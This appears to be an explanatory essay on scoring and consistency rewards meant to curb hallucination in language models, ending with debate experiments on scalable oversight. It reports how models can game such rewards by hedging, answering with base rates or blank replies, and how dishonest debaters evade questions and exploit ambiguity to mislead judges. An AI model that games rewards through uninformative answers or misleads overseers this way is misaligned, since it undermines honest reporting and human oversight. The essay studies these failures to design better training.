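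The designer still has to pick a level of detail, because a proper score rewards the model for stating its real confidence in its answer but not for choosing an informative answer. In the birth-date example, the expected scores are 0.16 for the year, 0.64 for the decade and 0.98 for the century, so the vaguest answer scores highest. Multiplying each score by the answer's specificity credit puts the decade back in first place, with 0.32 against 0.16 for the year and 0.098 for the century. The model still does best by stating its real confidence, since multiplying by a positive number doesn't change which *q* is best for a given answer.

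Grading probabilities for every possible year would make this choice unnecessary, but *Beyond Binary Rewards* calls listing and scoring every answer generally impractical when the set of possible answers is large.

### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

Developers often report calibration without a full proper score. The usual definition of calibration comes from the statistician Philip Dawid, who in 1982 described a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days when the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. A forecaster who knows almost nothing about the weather can still meet this standard.

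Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and has an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A better forecaster says "50%" on half of the days and "10%" on the other half, and it rains on 50% of the first group and 10% of the second. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but has an expected squared error of (0.25 + 0.09)/2 = 0.17.

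Forecasters call the difference of 0.04 resolution. It measures how far the rain frequencies in the different groups spread around the overall average. Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score equals the uncertainty of the weather itself (0.21 here), plus the calibration error, minus the resolution. A calibration test measures only the calibration error, so the forecaster who always predicts the average passes.

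Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can become well calibrated without knowing even the average. Their method uses only past weather, and in the long run it becomes as well calibrated as one likes on any sequence of wet and dry days. It works even if an opponent who knows the method and has seen every past forecast decides whether it will rain.

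An opponent who can predict today's forecast can ruin the forecaster's calibration by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. Foster and Vohra's forecaster prevents this by choosing at random. Suppose it has rained too often on days with a forecast of 30% and too seldom on days with a forecast of 40%. If it rains today, a forecast of 30% will make the forecaster's record worse and a forecast of 40% will improve it. If it stays dry, the reverse is true. The opponent has to act before seeing the random choice, so by picking between the two numbers with the right odds, the forecaster can keep both errors small on average whatever the opponent does.

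The method requires the outcome after each forecast, and a language model taking a fixed test usually doesn't get that feedback. But a model hardly needs it to be calibrated. If it is right 60% of the time, it can attach "60% confident" to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, though this doesn't help users tell its good answers from its bad ones. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error. If the same model were always right, it would have the worst possible calibration error, even though it would never hallucinate.

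A model can therefore score well on calibration with uninformative confidence levels, just as it can avoid a contradiction penalty with vague answers. A designer who wants stated confidence to help distinguish right answers from wrong ones should use the full Brier score, or report resolution alongside calibration.

### Burns's score for a whole distribution

Another approach is to score how a model spreads its probability over all the available answers. Burns (2025) objects in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* that a threshold treats all responses on the same side of it alike. For example, two models might each give 40% to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The first puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", and the second puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know". The correct option is the most probable one for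 both, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them.

Burns's Distributional Correctness Score is

(*p*_c − *P*_w) × (1 − *p*_idk)

where *p*_c is the probability on the correct answer, *P*_w is the total on wrong answers and *p*_idk is the probability on "I don't know". The first model scores −0.19 and the second 0.12. Full confidence in the right answer scores 1, full confidence in a wrong one scores −1, and complete abstention scores 0. Designers can also weight right and wrong answers differently, and with a weight of 1 on right answers and λ on wrong ones, the threshold for preferring an answer to abstention is again λ/(1 + λ).

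Burns tested six fairly small models on 12 benchmarks, adding "I don't know" as an option. On half of the benchmarks, every model's average score was negative. The highest average score was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, where its accuracy was 67.8%.

The number of options partly explains the negative scores, which Burns reads as a sign of a strong tendency to hallucinate. A model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0 with two options, −0.5 with four and −0.8 with ten, although it is no more confident in any wrong answer. On COPA and PIQA, which offer two options per question, all six models averaged slightly above zero. Comparing models on the same benchmark would be safer than reading much into whether a score is above or below zero.

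The score has a more serious problem as a reward, because it favors putting all the probability on one option. Suppose a model gives 60% to one answer and 40% to another, and these are its real chances of being right. Its expected score is 0.04, but it would rise to 0.20 if the model put everything on the first answer. The formula gives the same pattern in other cases. The model always does best by putting all its probability on one answer if that answer is above the threshold, and on "I don't know" otherwise. A model trained to maximize the score would lose the graded uncertainty that the score was supposed to measure, and would follow the same answer-or-abstain rule as before.

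Burns says the score is intentionally not a proper scoring rule. Burns argues that a factual question, unlike tomorrow's weather, already has a fixed answer, so it makes no sense to ask how often each option is correct. But a frequency does exist across questions. Of the answers a model gives with 60% confidence, some share will be right, and a user deciding whether to rely on one of them would want to know that share. Burns's score seems useful for diagnosing how an existing model distributes its uncertainty, but a poor choice for training.

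### Replies to the proposal

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) make the most sweeping criticism of Kalai and colleagues. *Incentives or Ontology?* argues that hallucination is built into the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer continues text according to statistical patterns and has to produce something, so they say it can't withhold an answer. They also say it has no internal sign that it has run out of facts. In their view, only an outside system that checks claims against a structured database and blocks the unsupported ones can eliminate false answers.

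The first part of this is weak. "I don't know" is also text, and GPT-5-mini gave no answer to nearly two-thirds of the SimpleQA questions. The second part is stronger. A penalty gives a model a reason to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, but, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes, it doesn't ensure that the model can recognize those cases. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) adds that Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to both missing knowledge and bad incentives but don't separate the two experimentally, so their argument doesn't show how many errors better scoring would remove.

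*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) collects some of the evidence on how well models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. A standard measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 50% for a useless signal and 100% for a perfect one. On realistic factual questions, published results cluster between 70% and 85%, so models do have some internal sign of error, but it is far from reliable.

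Yona and colleagues then simulated how many correct answers a model loses when it abstains to reduce errors. Their simulated model is well calibrated and wrong 25% of the time, and its confidence signal scores 71% on that measure. To cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining, it has to withhold 52% of its correct answers, or 39 of the 75 it would get right out of 100. With a signal at 85%, the loss is still about 28%, and it falls below 5% only when the signal reaches 95% or more. Good calibration does little to prevent this loss, because the loss depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

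They conclude that models should not be limited to answering or abstaining. A model that is 60% sure should give the answer and say that it is unsure, so that the user has a hypothesis to check. This seems right for many ordinary questions, though not where users ignore warnings. But a grader that accepts any hedged answer would reward a model for hedging everything. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that uniform hedging gives users no signal, and ask for hedges that reflect the model's confidence in each answer. The Brier score can enforce something close to this when the model states its confidence as a number. To score phrases such as "I think" or "possibly", someone first has to decide what numbers they stand for.

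A more practical worry is that models may not follow a stated penalty at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, all far smaller than the leading commercial ones. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, although a higher threshold should have made the models more cautious.

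The models failed to compare a probability with the threshold even when they didn't have to judge their own chances of being correct. Moon gave them the probability, for example "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%", together with the threshold, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.037. Even a gradual response to the threshold could have scored about 0.2.

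Larger models do better. The four in Kalai and colleagues' experiment abstained more as the threshold rose, though they still answered too often at 75% and 90%. Moon also cites a 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%, which suggests that it was responding partly to the mention of abstaining. An evaluator who sees abstention rise after adding a penalty to the prompt should therefore vary the size of the penalty and check whether the abstention rate changes with it.

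A developer can also apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had each model give its best answer, asked it separately whether that answer was correct, and used questions with known answers to convert the response into a probability. A simple program then withheld any answer whose probability was below the threshold. Raising the threshold can therefore only reduce the number of answers. At a threshold of 50%, this method clearly outscored the prompt with the "I abstain" line. But when Moon fitted the conversion on one set of trivia questions and used it on another that included more obscure subjects, the method did worse than that prompt at a threshold of 75%, because the probabilities no longer matched how often the answers were right.

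## Penalizing contradictions among a model's own answers

Developers can penalize contradictions even on questions that nobody can check, because finding a contradiction requires only the model's own answers. Suppose that before the 2026 World Cup a model gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. A team can't win without surviving the group stage, so at least one forecast must be wrong, and we can tell without knowing anything about football.

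*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses a similar example to explain how people might test models that know more than they do. If several questions are logically related in a known way, their true answers must fit that relation, whatever they are, so a model whose answers don't fit has made a mistake somewhere.

Passing a consistency check is much weaker evidence than failing one, because false or empty answers can also agree with each other. A model can pass most of these checks perfectly while saying nothing useful, for example by giving every question the same answer. Training on a consistency check therefore also requires something that penalizes uninformative answers.

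### Chatbots that contradict themselves

Chatbots of the late 2010s often contradicted what they had said a few lines earlier. Ordinary training did little to discourage this, because a contradictory sentence tends to share most of its words with the sentence it contradicts. After a line that included "I do not like running though", one model assigned a higher probability to "I love running" than to "I despise running".

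Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, retrained that model on pairs of sentences labeled as contradictory, neutral, or entailing (one sentence follows from the other). For the neutral and entailing pairs, they trained as usual, raising the probability of each word. For the contradictory pairs, they used an "unlikelihood" loss of −log(1 − *p*) per word, where *p* is the probability the model gives the word. The loss is near zero when *p* is small and grows without limit as *p* approaches 1, so training makes the contradictory reply less likely.

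They then gave the model two replies and recorded which one it assigned a higher probability. Training with the penalty raised how often it favored a neutral reply over a contradictory one from 18% to 78%. For replies that followed from the earlier sentence, the figure rose from 72% to 96%.

The loss doesn't penalize neutral replies, so a chatbot could avoid it entirely by answering everything with "That's nice." Only the ordinary training on human conversation discourages this, and only weakly, because chatbots trained that way already overuse common words. The most frequent words make up 40% of human usage but made up 49% of the original model's. The researchers could reduce this to the human level with a separate loss, but they did not report word frequencies for the model trained against contradictions. They tested that model on existing replies instead of having it write its own, so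 the experiment doesn't show whether it became vaguer.

The loss penalizes every word of a contradictory sentence, including the harmless ones, which might teach a model to avoid the whole topic. One published example is mildly reassuring. After a line about working in real estate for 12 years, the retrained model gave a reply with "fifteen years" a much lower probability than before, while the probability of a reply with the correct number stayed about the same.

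In *The Cringe Loss*, Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) take each word of a contradictory reply and train the model to prefer another word to which it already assigns a high probability. The trained model then writes new replies, a classifier labels them, and the training repeats. For a 400-million-parameter chatbot, the share of replies that the classifier accepted as non-contradictory rose from 79.3% to 96.5%.

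The model can satisfy this loss by replacing a contradictory detail with a bland phrase, since the alternatives come from its own most likely words. To check for this, Adolphs and colleagues measured how many words the model's replies shared with human replies to the same prompts. They explain, in a parallel experiment on toxic language, that this measure shows whether a model has settled on safe but generic responses. The overlap score rose slightly, from 18.0 to 18.4. But on their validation data, the second round of training reduced contradictions and also lowered the overlap somewhat, and they acknowledge that removing contradictions can lower performance elsewhere.

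They measured overlap in one set of conversations and contradictions in another, so the overlap score could miss generic replies in the conversations where contradictions were likely. In the toxic-language experiment, for example, the trained model began all three sample replies to abusive prompts with "I'm sorry", yet its overlap score on ordinary conversations was higher than the original model's. A stock apology may well be the best response to abuse, but the score did not reflect the habit.

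### A reward that "I don't know" cannot earn

*Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts* (Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych, 2020) addressed generic replies through the reward. Its chatbot had to play a person described by four or five facts, such as "i 'm 40 years old". For each fact, a classifier estimated the probability that a reply followed from it and the probability that the reply contradicted it. The reward was the average probability of following from a fact minus twice the average probability of contradicting one.

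With five facts, a reply that clearly follows from one and is neutral toward the others scores 0.2. A reply that contradicts one instead scores −0.4, and "I don't know" scores 0. This works like the penalty for wrong answers to short questions, with a neutral reply in place of abstention. Mentioning a detail raises the expected score if it is more than two-thirds likely to be right. If the reward had only the contradiction term, "I don't know" would have received the highest possible score.

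When the researchers rewarded only content, the chatbots became repetitive. One with the persona of an airplane mechanic kept saying "i fix airplanes", and one that liked hunting replied "hunting hunting hunting" to every message. The researchers then added rewards for staying on topic, for fluency and for not repeating words, and tuned the weight of each reward to make the replies resemble human ones.

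They also counted neutral replies before and after training. In human ratings of 100 replies from each version, neutral replies fell from 38.6% to 33.3% and contradictions fell from 17.7% to 14.0%. The automatic classifier also found fewer neutral replies, down from 87.0% to 83.4%, but almost no change in contradictions. These are modest effects in a small model, but the chatbot did not become more consistent by saying less.

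When Mesgar and colleagues trained a chatbot on only the fluency part of their reward, it contradicted its persona in 0.2% of replies, the lowest rate of any version, because 99.35% of its replies were neutral. They call neutral replies a trivial way to avoid contradictions.

The same comparison casts doubt on word overlap with human replies as a guard against vagueness. A chatbot trained only to avoid repetition gave neutral replies 95.9% of the time, yet it scored 17.9 on overlap, compared with 16.3 for the chatbot trained only on persona facts. The persona chatbot scored lower partly because it repeated itself so much. Even so, a developer who looked only at this score would have preferred the chatbot that revealed almost nothing about its persona.

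### Asking a model to check its own answer

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, then "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) tests for contradictions of this kind. A model first answers a question and then, in a separate prompt, judges whether the answer is correct. A model could achieve perfect consistency by judging every answer correct, but its judgments would be uninformative.

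They prevented this by shuffling the labels. For some tasks, they randomly asked the model for either a correct answer or a deliberately wrong one, so the later judgment sometimes had to be "true" and sometimes "false". For other tasks, the model had to pick the right one of two options, shown in random order. A model that always gives the same judgment scores about 50%.

On this test GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time and Alpaca-30B, an open model, 60%. The researchers then trained Alpaca on only those of its own responses where the answer and the judgment agreed. After they repeated the process twice, its consistency reached 94%. Accuracy usually improved too, but not always.

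| Model and task | Consistency | Score of its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-30B, staying in a persona, one round | 49.0% → 87.0% | 41.8 → 77.7 |
| Alpaca-30B, trivia, one round | 79.9% → 92.8% | 66.3 → 67.1 |
| Alpaca-30B, arithmetic puzzles, one round | 71.2% → 82.4% | 44.1 → 63.1 |
| Alpaca-30B, arithmetic puzzles, three rounds | 71.2% → 97.0% | 44.1 → 47.5 |
| Alpaca-7B, arithmetic | 50.4% → 86.4% | 39.3 → 36.9 |
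| Alpaca-7B, trivia | 68.5% → 75.6% | 62.6 → 50.4 |

On the arithmetic puzzles, two further rounds raised consistency by another 15 points but erased most of the gain in accuracy. The smaller model became more consistent about trivia and better at picking the correct one of two answers, but its own answers became much worse.

Training seems to help only if the consistent answers are more accurate than the rest. For Alpaca-30B on ordinary arithmetic, 83% of the answers that passed the consistency filter were correct, compared with 66% of all answers. For Alpaca-7B, the filter raised accuracy only from 39.3% to 42.7%, so training on the answers that passed could do little to improve the model.

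Shuffling prevents constant judgments, but a model can still give answers that are unusually easy to judge. In the persona task, the model writes in favor of something while playing a character who may oppose it, then has to identify the character from the text. GPT-3.5 often wrote that an agent with its persona could not argue for the topic, which made the character easy to identify, while GPT-4 never abstained. As a result, GPT-3.5 was consistent 79.6% of the time, compared with 52.0% for GPT-4.

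GPT-3.5's score shows that abstaining can raise measured consistency even after the shuffle. The score wasn't simply an artifact of the test, because refusing was the intended behavior in the half of the examples where character and topic conflicted. On a task about harmful questions, the GPT models gave the same stock reply whatever the question, and the researchers left those scores out. They tracked the quality of Alpaca's answers during training but not their length or specificity, so its answers may also have become easier to judge by containing less.

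### Chess engines and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues wanted checks that would still work once models surpass people, so they began with chess, where engines already do. Rotating a board with no pawns and no castling doesn't change who is winning, so an engine should evaluate both versions equally. They tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, on 200,000 such positions. Its ratings of the two versions differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases. Searching eight times as many moves reduced these failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

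A chess engine that rated every position as a draw would pass every consistency check, but it would lose its games. Game results are an outside measure of success that rules out this uninformative solution, even though people can't judge the individual ratings.

Decisions about bail have no such measure, since nobody finds out whether a jailed suspect would have committed another crime. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about 1,560 suspects, then asked again after making their criminal records better or worse. In 78 cases, the model denied bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. A judge who denied everyone bail would never make this mistake. The researchers suggest that the rate was only 5% because each case consisted of only a few facts, which makes it easy to apply a simple rule consistently. They add that the resulting decisions need not be correct.

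They also tested forecasts with four checks. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. Rewording a question shouldn't change the forecast. Predicted world records in the 100 meters shouldn't get slower over time. And by Bayes' rule, the probability of *A* given *B*, times the probability of *B*, should equal the probability of *B* given *A*, times the probability of *A*, because both products are the probability that *A* and *B* both happen.

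GPT-4's forecasts were inconsistent by more than 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 11% of the opposites, 12.5% of the rewordings, 16% of the trends and 59% of the Bayes questions. The researchers then tried to reduce these contradictions with a prompt, as a simple stand-in for training. When they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large errors fell to 2.9% on opposites but rose to 17.3% on rewordings, and did not improve on Bayes questions. They compared only the size of the contradictions, so their results don't show whether the forecasts also moved closer to 50%.

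### The forecaster who always says 50%

Suppose a forecaster gives every event the same probability, *c*. Each check then turns into a simple equation.

| Check | With a constant forecast | Constants that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings get the same probability | *c* = *c* | All |
| *P*(*A*) + *P*(not *A*) = 1 | 2*c* = 1 | 1/2 |
| *P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*) = *P*(*A* or *B*) + *P*(*A* and *B*) | 2*c* = 2*c* | All |
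| Bayes' rule | *c*² = *c*² | All |
| Three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, add up to 1 | 3*c* = 1 | 1/3 |
| *P*(*A* and not *A*) = 0 | *c* = 0 | 0 |

A forecaster who always says 50% passes the first four rows, including all the checks on probabilities that Fluri and colleagues used. The same would be true of their check on trends if the forecaster predicted the same record for every year, since a constant series never gets slower. (They measure violations by the rank correlation between forecasts and years, which is undefined for a constant series, so an evaluator would have to decide how to score it.)

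This forecaster fails the checks in the last two rows. Its probabilities for the three outcomes add up to 1.5 instead of 1, and it gives the impossible event 0.5 instead of 0. The only constant answer that passes the check on opposites is 1/2, so adding either of the last two checks rules out every constant answer. On its own, the three-outcome check would still allow a constant 1/3, and the impossible-event check would allow a constant 0.

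Of the two additions, the check on three outcomes is harder to get around. A model could pass the other by learning to recognize questions of the form "*A* and not *A*", answering those with 0, and still saying 50% to everything else. To pass the check on three outcomes, the model has to work out how many alternatives there are, which is harder if the evaluator asks about each outcome in a separate prompt. The evaluator can make this harder still by varying the number of outcomes and asking about combinations of them.

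### Cautious forecasts still pass

The weather forecaster who says "30%" every morning, because it rains on 30% of days, can pass all of these checks. The forecaster gives dry weather 70%, light rain 20% and heavy rain 10%, which adds up to 100%. If the forecaster treats the days as independent, the chance of rain is 9% for both of two days and 51% for at least one. These satisfy the third check, since 30% + 30% = 51% + 9%. The forecaster gives a 0% chance to rain and no rain on the same day.

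Adding more checks of this type would not help. They test only whether forecasts obey the laws of probability, and forecasts taken from any single probability distribution obey them, even if that distribution ignores everything known about tomorrow's weather. Consistency checks can rule out a forecaster who gives the same probability for every question, but not one who always gives each event's base rate, or overall frequency.

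Training could also move a model toward 50% gradually. Suppose it gives an event 90% and its opposite 40%. These add up to 1.3, an error of 0.3. If the model moves both forecasts halfway toward 50%, they become 70% and 45%, which add up to 1.15, an error of 0.15. That is below the 0.2 threshold Fluri and colleagues use for a large violation, although the model has learned nothing about the event.

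The same thing happens with every check that only adds and subtracts probabilities. Let *b* be a set of base rates that satisfies the check and *p* the model's forecasts. If the model changes each forecast to *b* + *s*(*p* − *b*), where *s* is between 0 and 1, the violation shrinks to *s* times its original size. For example, moving every forecast 20% of the way to its base rate removes 20% of each violation. (Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, so the reduction isn't exactly proportional, but the violation still disappears at the base rates.) Every small step toward the base rates lowers the penalty, so training can reach the uninformative solution gradually.

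Consistency checks can be a useful sign of forecasting ability before anyone trains models on them. Paleka and colleagues found in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) that models with more consistent forecasts also tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known, probably because better models are better at both. This correlation gives little reason to expect that training for consistency would improve forecasts, because a model can become more consistent by moving its forecasts toward base rates, without any of the knowledge that good forecasts need.

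A designer can address this by including some questions with known outcomes and scoring the forecasts with the Brier rule, which favors a forecaster who can tell when rain is likely and when it isn't over one who always says 30%. If no outcomes are available, comparing the spread of forecasts before and after training would at least show whether the model had moved toward the base rates.

### Finding labels that fit together

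Collin Burns and colleagues met the 50% problem in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They trained a small program to read a model's internal activity and give one probability, *p*, that a statement is true and another, *q*, that its negation is true. They had no correct labels, so they minimized

(*p* + *q* − 1)² + min(*p*, *q*)²

The first term checks whether the probabilities given to opposite statements are consistent, and answering 50% to both makes it zero. The second term penalizes that answer by adding 0.25, and the total reaches zero only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0.

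This guard requires confidence, but a confident answer can still be uninformative about the question. A program would also reach zero if it called every true statement false and every false one true, or if it confidently sorted the pairs by some unrelated property. The guard would also be a bad choice for forecasts, where 50% is sometimes the honest answer.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) have a model label many examples at once. They look for labels with high mutual predictability, meaning the model can predict each label from the others. Labels are very easy to predict if they are all the same, so they also penalize labels that conflict logically. On tasks such as checking solutions to math problems, models trained on these labels did about as well as models trained on correct ones.

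Logical rules differ in how well they prevent a model from giving every statement the same label. A rule that two different answers to a math problem can't both be right stops the model from labeling both "right", but still lets it label both "wrong". Comparisons allow a stronger rule. If one of two responses must be better, then exactly one of "*A* is better than *B*" and "*B* is better than *A*" is true, so the model can't label both true or both false. These methods choose between two labels, which leaves no room for a vaguer answer. Their success is evidence that consistency can bring out what a model knows, but it doesn't show how a model that writes free text would respond to the same pressure.

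### Rewarding the majority answer

A simpler method is to sample several answers to the same question and reward those that match the most common one. Researchers call this test-time reinforcement learning when they apply it to the problems the model has to solve. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) explain why it tends to leave a model with one answer.

Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the reward for an answer is the chance that another sample agrees with it, which is the answer's own probability. The average reward is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so the first answer scores above average and the other two below. Training makes the first answer more likely, which increases its advantage in the next round, and the second answer gradually disappears even if it was correct.

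Developers can counteract this with a term that rewards spreading probability over many answers. Hwang and Hwang analyzed one that pulls the model toward giving all answers equal probability. In their idealized model with ten possible answers, a strength below 0.1 lets the model settle on whichever answer was most common at the start. Above about 0.28, the model always ends up giving all ten answers equal probability, which is just as uninformative. Between these values, the result depends on the starting probabilities. They also prove that a term treating all answers alike never changes how the answers rank by probability, so it can keep a correct minority answer available but can't make it the most probable.

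They found the same tradeoff when they trained a small model on competition math problems. Adding a bonus for rare answers at the right point in the calculation prevented the collapse. The bonus raised the chance that at least one of 32 samples was correct but lowered the chance that a single sample was correct.

In these experiments the model collapsed onto one specific answer, so it became overconfident instead of vague. The math problems asked for a number and the multiple-choice questions for a letter. Open questions, which leave room for vaguer answers, could turn out differently. Suppose a model that is asked for a date answers "the 1940s" in 30% of samples, 1945 and 1946 in 20% each, and 1947 and 1948 in 15% each. Two random samples match 21.5% of the time, and "the 1940s" is the only answer that matches more often than that. Rewarding agreement would therefore train the model to stop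 naming a year, even though 70% of its samples do. "I don't know" has the same advantage, because a model's abstentions all match while its wrong guesses are often scattered. Hwang and Hwang did not test this case.

Training a model to agree with itself improves accuracy only to a limited extent, even when every answer is specific. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares three ways of choosing which of a model's solutions to train it on. Training on solutions that matched the correct answer raised its score on the math test MATH-500 by 5.5 points, compared with 4.5 for those that matched the consensus of other models and 1.5 for those that matched the model's own majority answer. The paper's explanation is that a model's samples repeat its systematic errors, which other models don't necessarily share. The gains are single estimates with no measure of their variability, so their order is more reliable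 than their sizes.

Models often repeat the same error. Zhang (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, examined answers to financial questions from two families of leading models and found that 60% of the wrong answers had a consistency of at least 0.8. In 77.7% of those cases, the model's answers were all the same, so any method that looks only for disagreement would miss almost half of all the errors. A contradiction penalty gives a model no reason to correct these errors. Asking follow-up questions, as debate methods do, would help only if the same mistake didn't carry over to the new answers.

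### Judges that contradict their own verdicts

Developers increasingly use models to judge the output of other models, and these judges can also contradict themselves, for example when the order of the options changes. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) had a judge compare pairs of moral arguments in both orders. The paper counted a verdict only if the same argument won both times, and treated any other result as an abstention. A judge that declared every pair a tie would never contradict itself, but its abstention rate would be 100%.

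A judge with 31 billion parameters abstained on 10.7% of pairs, while one with 4 billion abstained on 33.5%. On the pairs they resolved, the larger judge did not agree with people much more often. The researchers also trained the smaller model to write moral arguments, using that same model as the judge. According to the paper's subtitle, such training makes models "decisive but pliable", which is a different failure from vagueness.

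In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (November 2026), Liao, Nadeem and colleagues tested six judge models on 57 rules from OpenAI's published specification for its models. They asked each judge whether a response broke any of the rules, and also asked about each rule separately. The answers should agree, because a response that breaks one rule breaks the set. With only two rules, the two methods disagreed in roughly 10% to 30% of cases, and with all 57, in 40% to 80%.

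The judges were nearly always more lenient when they saw all the rules together. In one case, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the response gave doses and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the response broke the rule against giving regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violations when given all the rules.

Liao and colleagues trained one judge, Gemma-4-31B, to make its overall verdict match its verdicts on individual rules. A frozen copy of the original model judged each rule, and the reward was the probability that the trained judge's overall verdict agreed with the one implied by those judgments. Because the copy was frozen, the judge could not earn the reward by changing the judgments it was compared against. Two further rewards were given for listing a verdict on every rule and for reaching an overall verdict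 that followed from that list. A penalty for moving away from the original model discouraged changes to the verdicts on individual rules.

On new cases, disagreement fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The judge changed 36.4% of its overall verdicts but only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules. Its reasoning grew from about 1,600 to 2,200 tokens (words or parts of words) and covered the rules in more depth. The researchers also checked that it still used all three verdicts, "yes", "no" and "unsure". This mattered because most of the original disagreements came from leniency, so a judge that found a violation in every response might have scored well.

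They could also reduce disagreement by having a model rewrite the rules, which it did partly by adding priorities and exemptions. This creates another way to become consistent by saying less, since a judge can hardly contradict itself about rules with so many exemptions that nothing breaks them. To guard against this, the researchers penalized rewrites that departed from the rules' original intent.

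The specification has no official answer key, so the study can't show that the trained judge's verdicts became more correct. Liao and colleagues consider it equally valid to train in the other direction, making the verdicts on individual rules match the overall verdict. That would also have raised consistency, but the judge would have learned to overlook the melatonin advice even when it had nothing else to consider.

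## Asking follow-up questions so that evasion costs something

A consistency check doesn't catch an answer that is too vague to contradict anything, but an opponent can point out the vagueness and ask for the missing detail. In debate, a training method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides which is better. The judge may know far less than the models, but the hope is that someone who couldn't answer the whole question can still settle a dispute about one small part of it.

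Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer and the judge asks the questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which advisers had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with an adviser than with a debate. When the advisers were people, they caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. An adviser's replies can also influence what the judge asks next. Follow-up questions therefore seem to work better when they come from someone who knows where the weak points are.

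### Evasion in human debates

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues tested debate at OpenAI in 2019, with people playing the models, and described the results in *Writeup*. They used short, tricky problems from *Thinking Physics*. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

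At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. This didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it or call it too vague to answer, and judges lost track of which questions were still open. The debaters often just repeated the most persuasive parts of their arguments.

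In a debate about a melting iceberg, for example, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and then asked about something else. Barnes and colleagues explain that this debater was playing for time. But the reply contradicted nothing, and a judge could easily have taken it for a reasonable request for clarification.

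### Rules that narrow the debate

The researchers responded with a more rigid format. Each debater supports an answer with two to four short claims, and the opponent can object to any of them. The debater then concedes or disputes each objection. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the process repeats until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate, so changing the subject no longer helps.

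Debaters could still evade by using ambiguous words. For example, a debater might claim that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7), because three lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. Both supporting claims are true if "between" includes 5, but then the total counts 5 twice. The debater can include 5 when defending either claim, then insist that the ranges don't overlap when defending the total. In the physics debates, "the iceberg" included its air bubble at some points in an argument and excluded it at others.

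The judge couldn't simply rule against anyone who was ambiguous. With only 250 characters for an argument, the honest debater was ambiguous too.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano list the tactics they had met by December 2020 and the rules they had added to stop them.

| Tactic | Rule meant to stop it |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and changing the subject | Each round is about one disputed claim |
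| Making true claims that together suggest something false | The next round can be about whether the claims support the answer |
| Arguing over whether a loosely worded claim counts as true | The judge picks the better of two answers instead |
| Changing what a word meant | Cross-examination |
| Returning to the same question indefinitely | Choosing the next subject costs a small part of the score |
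| Overstating certainty | A proper scoring rule grades stated probabilities |

### Questioning an earlier copy

Cross-examination depends on saving a copy of a debater at the moment it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which has no access to anything that happened later and so can't adapt its answer to the current dispute. The questioning happens outside the main debate, and the opponent shows the judge only the useful parts. Because people can't be copied, Barnes and colleagues suggested approximations, such as questioning a teammate who has seen the debate only up to that statement.

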